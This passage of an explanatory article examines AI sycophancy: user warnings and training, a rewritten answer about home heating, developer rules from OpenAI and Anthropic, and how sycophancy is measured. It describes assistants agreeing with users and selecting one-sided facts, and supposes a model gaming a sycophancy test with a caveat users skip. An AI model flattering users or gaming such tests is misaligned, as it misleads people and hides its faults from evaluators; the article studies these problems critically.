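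Longer training could help more than a brief warning. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a review of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that teaching people about manipulative techniques in advance helped them tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. But most of that research used material such as social media posts, where nobody was agreeing with the reader. They also cite five other studies in which people learned to recognise emotional manipulation but became better at judging what was true only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

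Warnings can also make an AI less persuasive when it is right. In the experiment on perceived political bias, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economic policy. It was 28 per cent less persuasive to people who had read that it was biased against their party. Orchinik and Rand chose issues with good arguments on both sides, so they can't tell whether warned people became better judges or just harder to persuade.

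### The heating answer, rewritten

The remedies can be combined. Suppose the assistant in the heating case first asks the man why he thinks reheating the house uses more gas, then looks for evidence without taking his view into account. It still mistakenly ends up agreeing with him, but it now writes:

> The best argument against leaving the heating on is that a warm house loses heat faster than a cool one, just as hot coffee cools faster than lukewarm coffee. But cold walls take a lot of heat to warm up again, so I think leaving it on is cheaper, though I haven't calculated it. You could check by reading your gas meter on two days with similar weather, leaving the heating on all day on one and turning it off while you are out on the other. If the second day uses less gas, I'm wrong.

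Each change addresses a different way he could end up accepting a false answer. The opening question makes him more likely to start checking, because he has to put his reasons into words. The objection makes him more likely to find the error when he checks, because it reminds him of the coffee. Admitting that the answer is a guess and suggesting the meter make it easier for him to act on a doubt instead of deferring to a confident tone.

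Any of these changes can fail. He might answer the question by thinking up more reasons for his view, or ignore the objection because the assistant ends up agreeing with him. If the assistant had been right to agree, he would have spent two days reading his meter for nothing. That might be worthwhile for a heating bill, but not for checking which day to put the bins out.

### What developers ask of their models

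OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI told the models not to flatter users or agree with them all the time. It also said that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and that a model may acknowledge why somebody holds a view but should not change its own position just to agree.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also rejects flattery. It tells Claude not to intentionally create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing, and to examine convenient conclusions at least as strictly as inconvenient ones. The rule on selective framing comes closest to covering the heating case, but a model can select one-sided facts without intending to mislead, because the user's message made those facts relevant.

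A company can publish such rules without knowing whether they help users think. The sycophancy scores OpenAI published with GPT-5 in 2025 graded the model's replies. Scientific American reports that Cheng, Lee and colleagues want models audited for sycophancy before release, but those audits would also examine what the model writes. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention a newer test, ImpactBench, that is meant to estimate effects on people but uses simulated conversations.

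A model could score well on a test of wording by adding a polite caveat that every user skips. The experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Buçinca and colleagues have a better design, because they recorded how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. A test for sycophancy would also need to vary whether the answer agreed with the user.

### Who should do the checking?

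Kubsch thinks the lasting safeguard has to be in the user. A school can give its students a trustworthy assistant, but they will use others at home. Cognitive forcing has the same weakness, since it protects students only while they use the system that prompts them. In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) also favours teaching and proposes an AI literacy framework with eight learning outcomes.

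Ibrahim and colleagues conclude from their labels that developers need to improve the models themselves. They suggest that assistants offer several perspectives, or ask questions to help people reason before the assistant validates their view. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, also call for "calibrated friction" instead of unconditional agreement.

Georgetown Law (2025) doubts that companies will make such changes voluntarily, because the changes may conflict with how they earn money. Its proposals include recalling a chatbot if its maker can't stop dangerous sycophancy. Naveed and Fain's results show the commercial problem. Users rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 out of five for respect and the strongly sycophantic version 4.47.

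The evidence for training users is weaker so far. In Koyuturk and colleagues' study, training changed how GPT-4o responded but not how well people did. Kubsch accepts that people can only check claims against what they already know, and expects AI to widen the gap between well-prepared students and others. Buçinca and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since cognitive forcing mainly helped people who already liked thinking.

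Sycophancy also strengthens the case for changing the assistant. Even a careful user can't weigh a fact that he has forgotten and the assistant has left out, but the assistant could supply it in one sentence. Users would also have to check far too much to protect themselves, and Kubsch points out that checking everything repeats the work the AI was supposed to save. If the assistant marked the few claims most likely to be wrong, users could focus on checking those.

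But users will always meet assistants that don't do this, and they can learn some easy habits, such as asking a question without revealing the answer they hope for. Kubsch proposes giving students support that fades as they take over the checking. Researchers still need to test whether students keep checking once the support has gone, especially when the AI says they are right.
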